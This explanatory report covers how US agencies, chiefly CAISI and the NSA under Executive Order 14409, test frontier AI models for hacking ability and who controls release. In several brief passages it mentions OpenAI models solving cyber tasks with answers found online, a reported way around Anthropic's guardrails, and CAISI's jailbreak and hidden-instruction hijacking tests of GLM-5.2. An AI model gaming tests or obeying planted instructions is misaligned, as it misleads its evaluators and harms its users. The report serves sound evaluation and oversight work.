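# Who tests frontier AI models in the US government, and who decides on their release

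## Evaluation, release and the powers an agency needs

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The strongest can find unknown software flaws and write working attacks on them, and several US federal bodies now test for these and similar abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) examines models under agreements with their developers. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a non-regulatory agency of the Commerce Department. The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency, is responsible for a classified test of hacking ability. The Energy Department, the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and some White House offices also have roles. No federal law requires developers to submit models to any of these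 bodies before release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists such a requirement among the options Congress might consider.

### What testers do with a model

An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves, or how well its safeguards hold. A common form is the automated benchmark, a fixed set of tasks that a program gives to the model and scores. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced CAISI's draft guidance on these benchmarks in January 2026. The guidance describes them as useful to organizations short of time, expertise or resources, but unable to meet every objective.

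"The Last Ones" is a more elaborate test. It uses a cyber range, a simulated corporate network, with about 20 machines on four subnets and built-in weaknesses that lead from one to the next. The model starts with a foothold in the network and has to get through 32 steps to complete the attack, which would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. In July 2026 CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, on this range. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the model reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts, each limited to 100 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). The most cyber-capable American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the best of them finished six or seven times in ten.

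One finished run is enough to show that Kimi K3 can attack a small, badly defended company network by itself, once someone has let it in and told it to attack. The run is little evidence of what the model could do to a well-defended network, because the range has no defenders at work, no penalty for setting off alarms, and a route to the goal that its builders put there on purpose. Results also depend heavily on the choice of task. Kimi K3 looks a little over half as good as its American rivals on the range, but far behind them on ExploitBench, which the same assessment used. ExploitBench is a set of 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and the model has to turn each known flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 never became able to run code of its choice on the target, which is the worst outcome for a victim, while the leading models did so on an average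 of 20 of the 41 tasks.

Testers also need to check how a model earned its score. Many cyber tests hide a string of characters, called a flag, which the model is supposed to reach only by breaking in. NIST reported that when CAISI reviewed the transcripts of its runs on Cybench, a set of 40 such tasks, it found that OpenAI's models had solved some with the help of answers published online, GPT-5 in three cases and o3 in one. A tester who looked only at the total scores would have counted these as successful hacks.

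Testers want versions of a model with reduced safeguards because developers train their products to refuse dangerous requests and put filters around them. With those safeguards in place, a hacking test measures mostly how often the model refuses. Developers frequently give CAISI models with "reduced or removed safeguards", according to NIST's May 2026 announcement, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, and the American models in the Kimi comparison ran with theirs off. The underlying ability matters because safeguards can fail. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a US company reportedly warned senior officials in June 2026 that researchers had found a way around the guardrails on Anthropic's most advanced models. The drawback of testing without safeguards is that the scores describe a model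 ordinary customers never use, and a separate test is needed to measure how well the safeguards hold.

Before a model is released, its developer can still change it, and defenders can start repairing their systems. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* says that early access to the most capable closed systems gives people time to act before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. That time may be short, since UK AISI found that GLM-5.2, a freely downloadable Chinese model from June 2026, performed about as well on narrow cyber tasks as Anthropic's Opus 4.6 from February. This four-month gap comes from one comparison on one kind of task, but if it is typical, a few weeks of access before release adds a good deal to the time defenders have.

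### Stages of release

"Release" can mean several things, and much of the argument about who controls it depends on which meaning is used. A new model is first used only by the developer's staff, and outsiders may not know it exists. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of models that were still unreleased.

The developer may then give the model to selected partners, such as companies that run power grids or maintain widely used software. Paying customers and the general public get access next, through an app or a programming interface, while the model runs on computers the developer controls. Models from the same family can be at different stages at the same time. The Associated Press (2026) reported that in June 2026 Anthropic released Fable 5 widely but kept tight limits on Mythos 5, the more advanced model of which Fable is a restricted version.

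Some developers go further and publish the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. This often follows a hosted release. Moonshot AI, for example, offered Kimi K3 as a service on July 16, 2026 and scheduled the release of its weights for July 27 at the latest. Unlike the earlier steps, publishing weights cannot be reversed. Anthropic switched off Fable and Mythos for every user in the world in June 2026, but no one can switch off copies of a model on other people's computers. Anyone who runs a copy can also get around its safeguards, as NIST (2026) noted in its assessment of GLM-5.2.

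The federal scheme of June 2026 gives the government up to 30 days to test a model before the date the developer plans to give it to trusted partners, the organizations chosen to receive it before general release. Internal use of a model does not trigger this testing period. The program does not cover open-weight models, as the White House told major developers in August, on the same day that National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross called for the world to adopt American open-source AI, according to Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026).

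### Five assets

How much an agency can do about a frontier model depends on five things: access to the model, staff and computing power, classified knowledge, legal power to compel or forbid, and access to the president's decisions.

Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (2026) distinguishes between using a model through a service the company controls, installing a version inside a government environment, and having access for security testing of classified networks. An agency that depends on a commercial model can lose access because of a dispute it isn't involved in. Parts of the NSA temporarily lost Mythos 5 because of an export-control dispute between Anthropic and the administration.

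Staff and computing power limit how much testing an agency can do with the access it has. Ten attempts by one model at a single test, The Last Ones, can use up to a billion tokens, and someone then has to work out whether the model cheated.

Testers with classified knowledge can ask questions that outsiders could not ask or could not grade, such as whether a model can find the weak points of a particular foreign network or whether its account of a weapon is correct. The New York Times reported, according to Defense One, that the NSA was using Mythos to test the defenses of US military networks and to see whether the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks. CAISI's task is to lead the unclassified evaluations, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the center's official page under the name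 it took in autumn 2026. Its agreements with developers also allow testing in classified settings.

Legal power is the ability to make a developer hand over a model or to stop its release. An agency without that power depends on the last asset, because its findings have no effect unless somebody with authority hears them and acts. Executive Order 14409 (EO 14409), the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, settles some of this by naming who decides and who advises. The NSA's director decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model", one whose hacking ability passes a classified threshold. The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the director of CISA. NIST advises on the design of the test, but the order does not list it among those the director must consult on the decision.

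No agency holds all five assets, and an asset does not always go to the agency with the most obvious use for it. In April 2026 the NSA and CAISI had Anthropic's Mythos Preview, an early version held back because of its hacking ability. Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026) reports that CISA, which defends civilian networks, did not have it.

### What a statute, an order and an agreement can bind

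A statute is an act of Congress, and it can bind private companies. A president cannot create or abolish statutory authority by order. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license before giving any foreign person access to Mythos or Fable, including its own foreign employees. The department cited the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and regulations administered by its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Anthropic said it could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice and disabled both models for everybody. But a statute authorizes only what its text covers, and it is doubtful that this one covers the directive. Mayer Brown points to three BIS advisory opinions under which remote use of cloud software is not an export, and a customer of Anthropic has sued to have the directive set aside.

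An executive order is an instruction from the president that binds officials in the executive branch. A presidential memorandum works the same way. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), on AI in national security, is addressed to fifteen federal officials. An order can bind a company only by telling an official to use a power that a statute already grants. President Biden's 2023 AI order, for example, relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to require developers to report on their most powerful models.

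EO 14409 makes no such demand, and it states that nothing in its testing section authorizes mandatory licensing or preclearance of AI models. That assurance is weaker than it sounds because a president can revise or repeal an order at any time, as Linklaters (2026) warns its clients. It also covers only what the section authorizes, and another clause preserves the authority agencies have by law. Ten days after President Trump signed the order, Commerce imposed its license requirement on Anthropic.

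CAISI gets access to models through voluntary agreements, which bind developers only to the terms they accept. A developer that has not signed one has no obligation to CAISI. In practice, a company may find it hard to refuse. Ropes & Gray (2026) expects that if most developers join the scheme under EO 14409, participation could become a standard of care, with informal pressure on those who stay out. An early sign of this came on June 26, two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, when another developer gave its new models first to a small group of partners at the government's request.

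Classifying a document limits who may read it but doesn't affect whether it binds anyone. The benchmark under EO 14409 is classified, so a developer may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold. In Breaking Defense (2026), Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute objects that a company can decline to hand over its model but cannot decline the label, which comes from a test it "can't see or contest". The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the NSA both sets the standard and judges who meets it, with no outside check. There is a reasonable case for some secrecy, since a developer cannot train a model on test questions it has never seen, and a published list of dangerous skills would interest attackers.

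An unpublished government document is not necessarily classified, and it can still be binding. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government did not publish its directive to Anthropic. The company still obeyed it. The White House finalized the voluntary testing framework at the start of August, according to Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026), but had not published it by September 9, when Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the president to release it.

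### From the 2023 order to the accord

On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed the first major order on AI safety, which gave developers testing and reporting duties. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025. In June 2025, according to NIST, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the agency's testing body, the AI Safety Institute, as CAISI. On June 2, 2026, Trump signed EO 14409, which brought back testing before release as a voluntary scheme limited to cyber capabilities. On September 29, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*) but creates no legally binding rules (Kanchwala, 2026, *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*).

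### The agencies against the five assets

The table covers the main bodies up to early December 2026. ONCD is the White House office of the National Cyber Director, and OSTP is the White House office of the president's science adviser. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) is the part of the Energy Department that maintains nuclear weapons.

| Body | Access to models | Staff and computing power | Classified knowledge | Legal power over developers | Access to the president's decisions |
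|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI (Commerce) | By agreement, before release | Over 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Limited; leads unclassified tests | None | Through the Commerce Secretary |
| BIS (Commerce) | No testing role | Export-control specialists | Intelligence on foreign buyers | Export licenses; reach over models disputed | Through the Commerce Secretary |
| NSA (Defense) | Mythos; voluntary 30-day window | Cyber specialists | Foreign and military networks | Labels models; cannot block release | Through the Defense Secretary |
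| NNSA (Energy) | Joint work with CAISI | National laboratories | Nuclear weapons | None specific to AI | Through the Energy Secretary |
| CISA (Homeland Security) | No Mythos Preview in April 2026 | Network defenders | Threats to civilian networks | None; directives bind civilian agencies | Consulted on the NSA's label |
| Treasury | Shares in EO 14409 scheme | No specific 2027 request for AI clearinghouse | Threats to banks | None specific to AI | Cabinet secretary |
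| ONCD and OSTP | Through other agencies | Small policy staffs | Agencies' reports | None | Direct |

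## The Commerce Department's testing center

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office inside NIST that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and helps industry develop voluntary standards. President Biden's 2023 order established it as the AI Safety Institute, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. In late May 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described it as a place to find out whether a model is safe, but said "we're not going to regulate it", as quoted in ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. A week later, he dropped "safety" from the office's name. He complained that earlier officials had used national security as a cover for "censorship and regulations", MeriTalk reported.

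The autumn 2026 name replaced "AI" with "Super Intelligence", President Trump's preferred term for the technology. The duties that NIST lists under the new name closely follow those of 2025. CAISI tests for "demonstrable risks" in cybersecurity, biology and chemical weapons. It also compares American models with foreign ones and checks models from rival countries for hidden backdoors. CAISI is also supposed to help protect American companies from foreign regulation that the government considers burdensome, which is an odd fit with its other duties because it means promoting the industry it tests.

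No act of Congress establishes or protects CAISI. Congress founded NIST by statute and pays for CAISI's work, but that funding does not make the center permanent, and Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that the law does not set out the center's responsibilities. CAISI survived the revocation of Biden's order because the new administration wanted to keep it, and a later one could close it or give its work to another body. A House bill, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would write the center into law.

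### A tester that cannot punish

NIST develops measurements and technical standards. It cannot fine an AI company, license a model or order one off the market. That probably makes developers more willing to cooperate. A company that gives CAISI a model with its filters switched off is showing the government the most dangerous version of its product, but CAISI cannot penalize the company for what it finds.

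Senator Ted Budd (2026), a Republican, wrote to the White House in June that NIST's experts had become a trusted resource for the leading developers. OpenAI had called for a stronger CAISI earlier that month, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. Companies have good reason to prefer a tester that can't punish them, so their support is weaker evidence of CAISI's quality than it looks.

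Nobody has to act on CAISI's findings. The clearest case is the Commerce Department's June 2026 directive against Anthropic. CAISI seems to have tested the model only days before Anthropic took it offline, and CAISI's director reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. Transformer found little sign that the testing or the briefing affected the decision, even though CAISI is part of the Commerce Department.

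The episode may also make developers more cautious about dealing with CAISI. CAISI has no power to restrict a model, but its parent department claims that power under export-control law. A developer can't rule out that what CAISI learns will reach the officials who issue export licenses.

### Agreements with five developers

CAISI gets models from five American developers under voluntary agreements. The agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic date from August 2024, and CAISI later renegotiated them to fit the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced three more, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

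The agreements let CAISI test models before and after public release and do related research. Testing after release matters because developers change their safeguards over time and users find unforeseen ways around them. NIST says developers "frequently" hand over models with reduced safeguards, which suggests that the practice is common but not necessarily required. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reported that CAISI would test the three companies' models in classified settings, but NIST's wording only allows for such testing and does not confirm it.

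It is unclear how far the agreements are binding. A spokesperson told Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs", or memoranda of understanding. Such memoranda often record what two parties intend to do without creating duties that a court would enforce, but they can contain binding clauses, for instance on trade secrets. NIST's announcement only summarizes the agreements and leaves open whether a developer must submit every new model, how long before release it must do so, and whether it can withdraw. The announcement refers to "voluntary product improvements", so a developer apparently has no obligation to fix what CAISI finds.

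Later in May the Commerce Department took down the part of its website that described the three new agreements, and according to Transformer it gave no explanation. NIST had also sent out the announcement as an email bulletin. CAISI seems to have kept testing frontier models as it always had, according to two people familiar with its role who spoke to Transformer.

### Borrowing experts through TRAINS

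A small computer-science team can't judge every answer a model gives. It takes a chemist to tell whether instructions for making a nerve agent would work, and some questions about weapons also require classified knowledge. CAISI gets this expertise from the TRAINS Taskforce (Testing Risks of AI for National Security), a group of experts it convenes from several agencies. According to NIST, evaluators from across the government can join CAISI's tests and regularly give feedback through the taskforce. CAISI also works on test methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security Departments and with the intelligence agencies.

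The arrangement also helps other agencies, because an agency without its own agreement with a developer can see an unreleased model through CAISI. Its weakness is that the experts still work for their own agencies. CAISI can invite them but has no evident power to assign them, and their agencies may need them most when a worrying model arrives.

### How CAISI tested a Chinese model

CAISI's published evaluations since its 2025 renaming deal mainly with Chinese models and use American ones for comparison. It reported on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and May 2026. In between, NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that the Moonshot AI model was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025.

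CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows its methods in detail. The Beijing company Z.ai published the model's weights on June 16, 2026, and CAISI finished its assessment 22 days later. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers instead of using Z.ai's service. To check its setup, it repeated two of the tests for which Z.ai had published scores and got matching results. It accessed the American models through cloud services.

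The table gives some of the scores, all in percent.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on Chrome's JavaScript engine) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 | No score |
| CTF-Archive Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 | 32 (estimate) |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 43.8 |
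| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing real software bugs) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 73.6 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 90.4 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (school competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 97.1 |

On ExploitBench, the model also received the patch that repairs each flaw. CAISI gave partial credit by checking for 16 signs of progress, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice. The score is the share of these signs that the model reached across all 41 flaws.

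All five models do very well on the mathematics and science tests, so the two software tests are more useful for comparing them. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on standard coding benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Verified, whose problems are public, GLM-5.2 scored 12 points below Opus 4.8. On PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published, it scored 19 points below Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than even the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test of its own.

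A model can pick up the answers to public problems during training, so private tests are one of the more useful things a government tester can offer. Some of the difference may still come from the kind of work, since translating a program and repairing one are separate skills. The set-up also affected the mathematics scores, which were 5 to 10 percent lower without the Z.ai prompt that CAISI used.

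To put models on a single scale, CAISI uses item response theory, a method that school examiners developed to compare students who answer questions of varying difficulty. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty δⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

pᵢⱼ = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, and scales its charts so that a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points higher has ten-to-one odds of solving it, or about a 91 percent chance.

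CAISI fitted this formula to 15 benchmarks and 35 models to estimate overall ability. GLM-5.2 matched OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was then about six months old. On a separate scale for cyber ability, it matched Opus 4.6 from February, as UK AISI also found. Two government testers therefore found a gap of about four months in cyber ability, which makes the figure more credible than a single comparison would.

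A single score leaves out a lot about how models compare. GPT-5.5 did at least as well as Mythos Preview on the hacking puzzles but much worse on ExploitBench, so how the two rank depends on the kind of hacking.

CAISI also tested GLM-5.2's safeguards. The model refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. But it never refused on ten ExploitBench tasks, which involved building working attacks with no stated criminal purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

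The results were better on hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model reads while working for a user. None of the publicly known attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. CAISI treats its misuse results as a minimum estimate of how far the model can be misused, because it tried only prompts and did not alter the model's weights.

In the ability tests, "safeguards off" meant only that the American models ran without the filters used in their public versions. The refusals that their developers had trained into them stayed in place. If a model declined some of the hacking tasks, its score understates what it could do for someone who removed those refusals too. For the safeguard tests, CAISI used the American models as the public gets them.

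### Money, staff and directors

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, UK AISI, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 total at about $15 million, including part of a $10 million loan it is getting over two years from the Technology Modernization Fund, a federal fund for improving government computer systems. By that count, UK AISI has almost six times as much money. Both comparisons imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

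CAISI's staff are highly regarded, and include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who used to lead work at OpenAI on making models behave as intended. But CAISI is smaller than UK AISI, and this may affect what it produces. Transformer points out that OpenAI's published safety document for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from CAISI. CAISI may still have found problems and reported them privately.

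Besides testing models, CAISI was working in the spring of 2026 on standards for AI agents and on evaluation methods for the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies. It also had a project with the nonprofit OpenMined on evaluating models without exposing confidential data, according to Edwards (2026), in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*.

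CAISI had three heads between April and July 2026. In April, the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, after four days as director. Transformer links the removal partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for "any lawful purpose". Chris Fall took over the same month and resigned on July 20. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Quartz (2026). Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, has cited press reports that the White House forced out Fall too, but the department confirmed only that Fall resigned.

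Arvind Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University who had become NIST's director in June, then became CAISI's acting head as well, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. The department promised a permanent director within weeks. In early November CAISI still had none, and former officials told ABC News that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Raman also runs the rest of NIST, so CAISI has had no full-time director to argue for it while other agencies took on similar work.

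### The halt to public reports

On June 9, 2026, a week after President Trump signed EO 14409, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they put the order into effect. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross was one of those officials, according to Gizmodo's summary of the report. CAISI could still test models and work with other agencies. The Journal's unnamed sources linked the decision to fears that people would use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons.

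Rivalry between offices may have contributed. Some officials thought the order assigned a new group to work that CAISI was already doing, and the Journal described the order as a win for Cairncross and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISI has only an advisory role in the scheme.

CAISI still published some assessments during the halt. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) came out on July 17, more than five weeks after the Journal's story, and the joint British and American assessment of Kimi K3 followed the same month. Both cover Chinese models whose developers had released the weights or were about to. The administration may have allowed reports on such models while keeping tests of American ones private, but this is a guess from two cases. It is unclear whether the pause ended after the White House finished its testing framework in August. In November, ABC News still described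 CAISI as having stopped publishing, and the White House did not answer the network's specific questions about the center.

The published reports were also narrower than the administration's own policy called for. In its 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration told CAISI to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party positions and censor answers, and to publish the results "as appropriate". The GLM-5.2 assessment has no section on this. In a letter on August 13, Khanna asked Lutnick whether CAISI would test for propaganda and censorship in future. He also asked why the reports were blocked, the web pages about the agreements removed and the directors replaced, and requested answers by September 1.

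Ten days earlier, five Democrats in the U.S. Senate (2026) had written to the White House and three cabinet secretaries. They asked which agencies and officials judge a model's risks and decide on its release, what role CAISI plays, and whether independent experts could take part in the government's benchmarking. Budd, a Republican, was also concerned about the halt. In June he had asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible" and work alongside the NSA.

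Besides the case for secret test questions, there are other good reasons to keep some results private. A report that ranks models by their skill at particular attacks could help a criminal choose one, and developers may be less willing to hand over unreleased models if they expect the weaknesses to become public. These arguments are strongest for unreleased American models and for the details of working attacks. They are weak for a model like GLM-5.2, which an attacker can download and test. CAISI's assessment of it gives scores and methods but no usable attack code.

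Secrecy also hurts people outside government. Budd argues that published findings help other researchers improve their own tests, and that CAISI's work on security flaws in DeepSeek's models helped businesses avoid unsafe products. Without the reports, outsiders can't check CAISI's methods or find out whether a company released a model despite a bad result. Hiding such releases matters more for CAISI than it would for a regulator, because CAISI can't order a company to do anything. It could still embarrass a company by publishing a finding, but the June instruction took away most of that influence.

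## The NSA's classified cyber tests and the 30-day access window

EO 14409 made the NSA the government's main judge of how well AI models can hack. Before the order, Nextgov/FCW's *Anticipated executive order could give NSA a role* (2026) cited a Washington Post report that spy agencies and the Commerce Department were at odds over model testing. The order set up classified tests and a period of early access, both separate from the agreements CAISI kept with developers.

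### What the NSA brings

The NSA breaks into foreign networks to gather intelligence and helps defend American military and classified networks, so its staff know things about hacking that a civilian tester can't easily learn. CAISI's ExploitBench runs measured how well models attacked known flaws in one part of a browser. People who attack and defend real networks can also judge whether an attack would get past working defenses and whether it would give a foreign spy service anything new.

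The NSA is used to working with private companies. The Washington Times (2024) expected the NSA's partnerships with AI firms to resemble its work with cybersecurity companies against foreign hackers. NSPM-11, the memorandum President Trump signed three days after EO 14409, gave the agency's AI Security Center the new task of helping industry secure data centers and advanced AI technology. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include joint testing and research, so the NSA may advise developers on security as well as test their models.

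The NSA is also a customer. Its deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said in late August, "We want access to all the models," according to Defense One. NSPM-11 directs defense and intelligence agencies to form close partnerships with industry and to give their staff the most advanced models without delay. In May, Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat, argued that it would be "insane" to deny the NSA the most capable hacking tools (Defense One, 2026). The agency obtained exceptions from Anthropic that let it use Mythos while its parent, the Defense Department, was fighting the company in court over limits on military use.

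The NSA has a conflict of interest because it both spies and defends. When a model finds an unknown flaw in common software, the NSA could tell the maker, who would fix it, or keep the flaw secret and use it against foreign networks that run the same software. The order calls for rules on how the government may use the models it receives, but leaves their content to a framework that the White House has not published. The NSA also advises a clearinghouse that the order created to get software flaws repaired, so the agency has some responsibility toward defenders. Kosiba said people would always check the agency's use of AI for compliance with surveillance law. That is a useful safeguard for privacy, but it doesn't determine which flaws the agency would report.

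### How 90 days became 30

By early May 2026, the administration was planning an order on model reviews. Officials were also discussing having the Pentagon lead safety tests of AI systems before federal, state and local governments used them, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026). One of Axios' two sources said work on this plan began before Anthropic announced Mythos, so the alarm over Mythos doesn't fully explain why defense agencies ended up in the lead.

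On May 19, the Office of the National Cyber Director briefed companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Reflection AI on the draft order. Reuters' *White House briefs AI firms on plans for model review* (2026), citing The Information, said that Trump could sign it on May 21. Trump called off the signing ceremony a few hours beforehand. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026).

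The draft proposed 90 days of early access. White House AI adviser David Sacks reportedly led the opposition to it, and the order Trump signed on June 2 allowed 30. Sacks called the change a "game changer" because AI companies could now take part "without delaying new model releases".

That is plausible if the 30 days overlap with a developer's own final checks. A 90-day wait would have been much harder on developers. GLM-5.2 had matched an American model's cyber ability within about four months, so a developer that held its model back for 90 days could lose most of a four-month lead. Thirty days leaves less time for testing, but probably enough for a basic assessment. CAISI finished its unclassified assessment of GLM-5.2 in 22 days. A classified assessment could take longer, and several developers may have models ready for testing at the same time.

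The officials who rewrote the order also discussed its legal basis. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes a government list of secret documents that includes a seven-page draft of the order dated May 24, three days after the canceled ceremony. According to the list, the draft contains a discussion of legal authorities between the National Cyber Director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. Just Security points out that the final order cites no specific statute for the scheme. The lack of a statute would be a problem mainly if officials tried to compel companies to cooperate, since the government needs little legal power to ask them.

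### Who writes the test

Section 3 of EO 14409 gave the Treasury, Defense (acting through the NSA) and Homeland Security (acting through CISA) 60 days, until August 1, to produce a classified benchmark for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for sharing models. The three departments must consult some other officials but don't have to follow their advice. The order separately lists the people whom the NSA's director must consult before making a "determination" about covered frontier models.

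| Official | Benchmark and framework | The "determination" |
|---|---|---|
| Treasury Secretary | Designs | Not listed |
| NSA director | Designs, for the Defense Secretary | Decides |
| CISA director | Designs, for the Homeland Security Secretary | Consulted |
| National Cyber Director | Consulted, for the White House Chief of Staff | Consulted |
| President's science adviser | Consulted | Consulted |
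| NIST director | Consulted, for the Commerce Secretary | Not listed |
| Other Defense Department officials | Not listed | Consulted as appropriate |

The three departments formally have equal standing, but the Congressional Research Service (CRS) treats the NSA as the lead agency for the benchmark. The NSA probably does lead in practice, since the Treasury has little experience breaking into networks. The order provides no new money for the work, and CRS found it unclear what resources the benchmark would need.

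The benchmark covers only "advanced cyber capabilities". A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall below the threshold.

The order doesn't specify what form the threshold should take. It could be a score on a set of tasks or a single feat, such as taking over a network without help, and the choice affects which models are covered. A model like Kimi K3 might meet a threshold based on The Last Ones, a simulated network attack that it once completed, but not one based on full success in ExploitBench.

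The departments also have to decide how the threshold should change as models improve. A fixed threshold would eventually cover nearly every new model. One that rose with the best models would keep the number of models reviewed manageable, but models just below the top would escape review even if they could do as much damage as those the NSA had worried about a year earlier. The order tells the departments to "maintain" the benchmark as well as develop it, so they can presumably revise it.

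### From a request to early access

Section 3(b)(i) of the order lets a developer ask the government whether a model still under development counts as a covered frontier model. An early answer lets the developer plan its launch around the review, and Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that companies wanted that clarity. But the order names no office to handle requests, sets no deadline for a reply and doesn't list what the developer has to provide.

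If the NSA finds that a model is covered, section 3(b)(ii) lets the developer give the government access to it for up to 30 days. This provision applies to models that are already covered, but the NSA can hardly tell whether a model is covered without testing it. On a literal reading, the government would need some access before the 30 days begin, so its total time with the model could be longer than a month. The framework may avoid this by merging the testing with the 30-day access period.

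The order is also vague about the purpose of the 30 days. The Congressional Research Service assumes that agencies would use them to examine the model and look for offensive and defensive uses. Agencies could also use the time to repair government systems. Section 3(b)(ii) does not restrict agencies to testing the model, so the restrictions in the framework would determine whether the NSA could use it on intelligence targets during this period.

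The government is supposed to protect developers in return for access to their models. The order mentions confidentiality, cybersecurity, intellectual property and nondisclosure, as well as "insider-risk", the danger that an authorized user leaks or steals the model. Anyone who stole the weights would have the model without its filters. The Congressional Research Service warns that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems could attract attackers, and that developers may face probing questions about their training data and their models' design.

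A developer can delay a proper assessment by keeping an unreleased model to itself, because the NSA can't run its benchmark on a model it doesn't have. Before release, this weakens Koopman's objection that developers can't decline the label. Once the product goes on sale, the NSA can use it like any other customer, but by then the period for early access has passed. The label could still hurt the company's reputation or encourage other officials to act against it.

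### Thirty days before what?

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", which may be well before the public gets it. Suppose a developer plans to give its model to selected power companies and banks on September 1 and to the public on October 1. The government could have access from August 2, 60 days before the public. If the developer kept the model with its partners for three months, the government could have access about four months before the public.

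Several accounts of the order get this wrong or leave it out. Breaking Defense described the 30 days as coming before publication, while Defense One and the Congressional Research Service describe the timing correctly. The order doesn't use the word "exclusive" or stop a developer from showing the model to an outside evaluator during the 30 days. But in a lawsuit over the framework, Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) describes "exclusive access" for the government before developers could give the model to anyone else.

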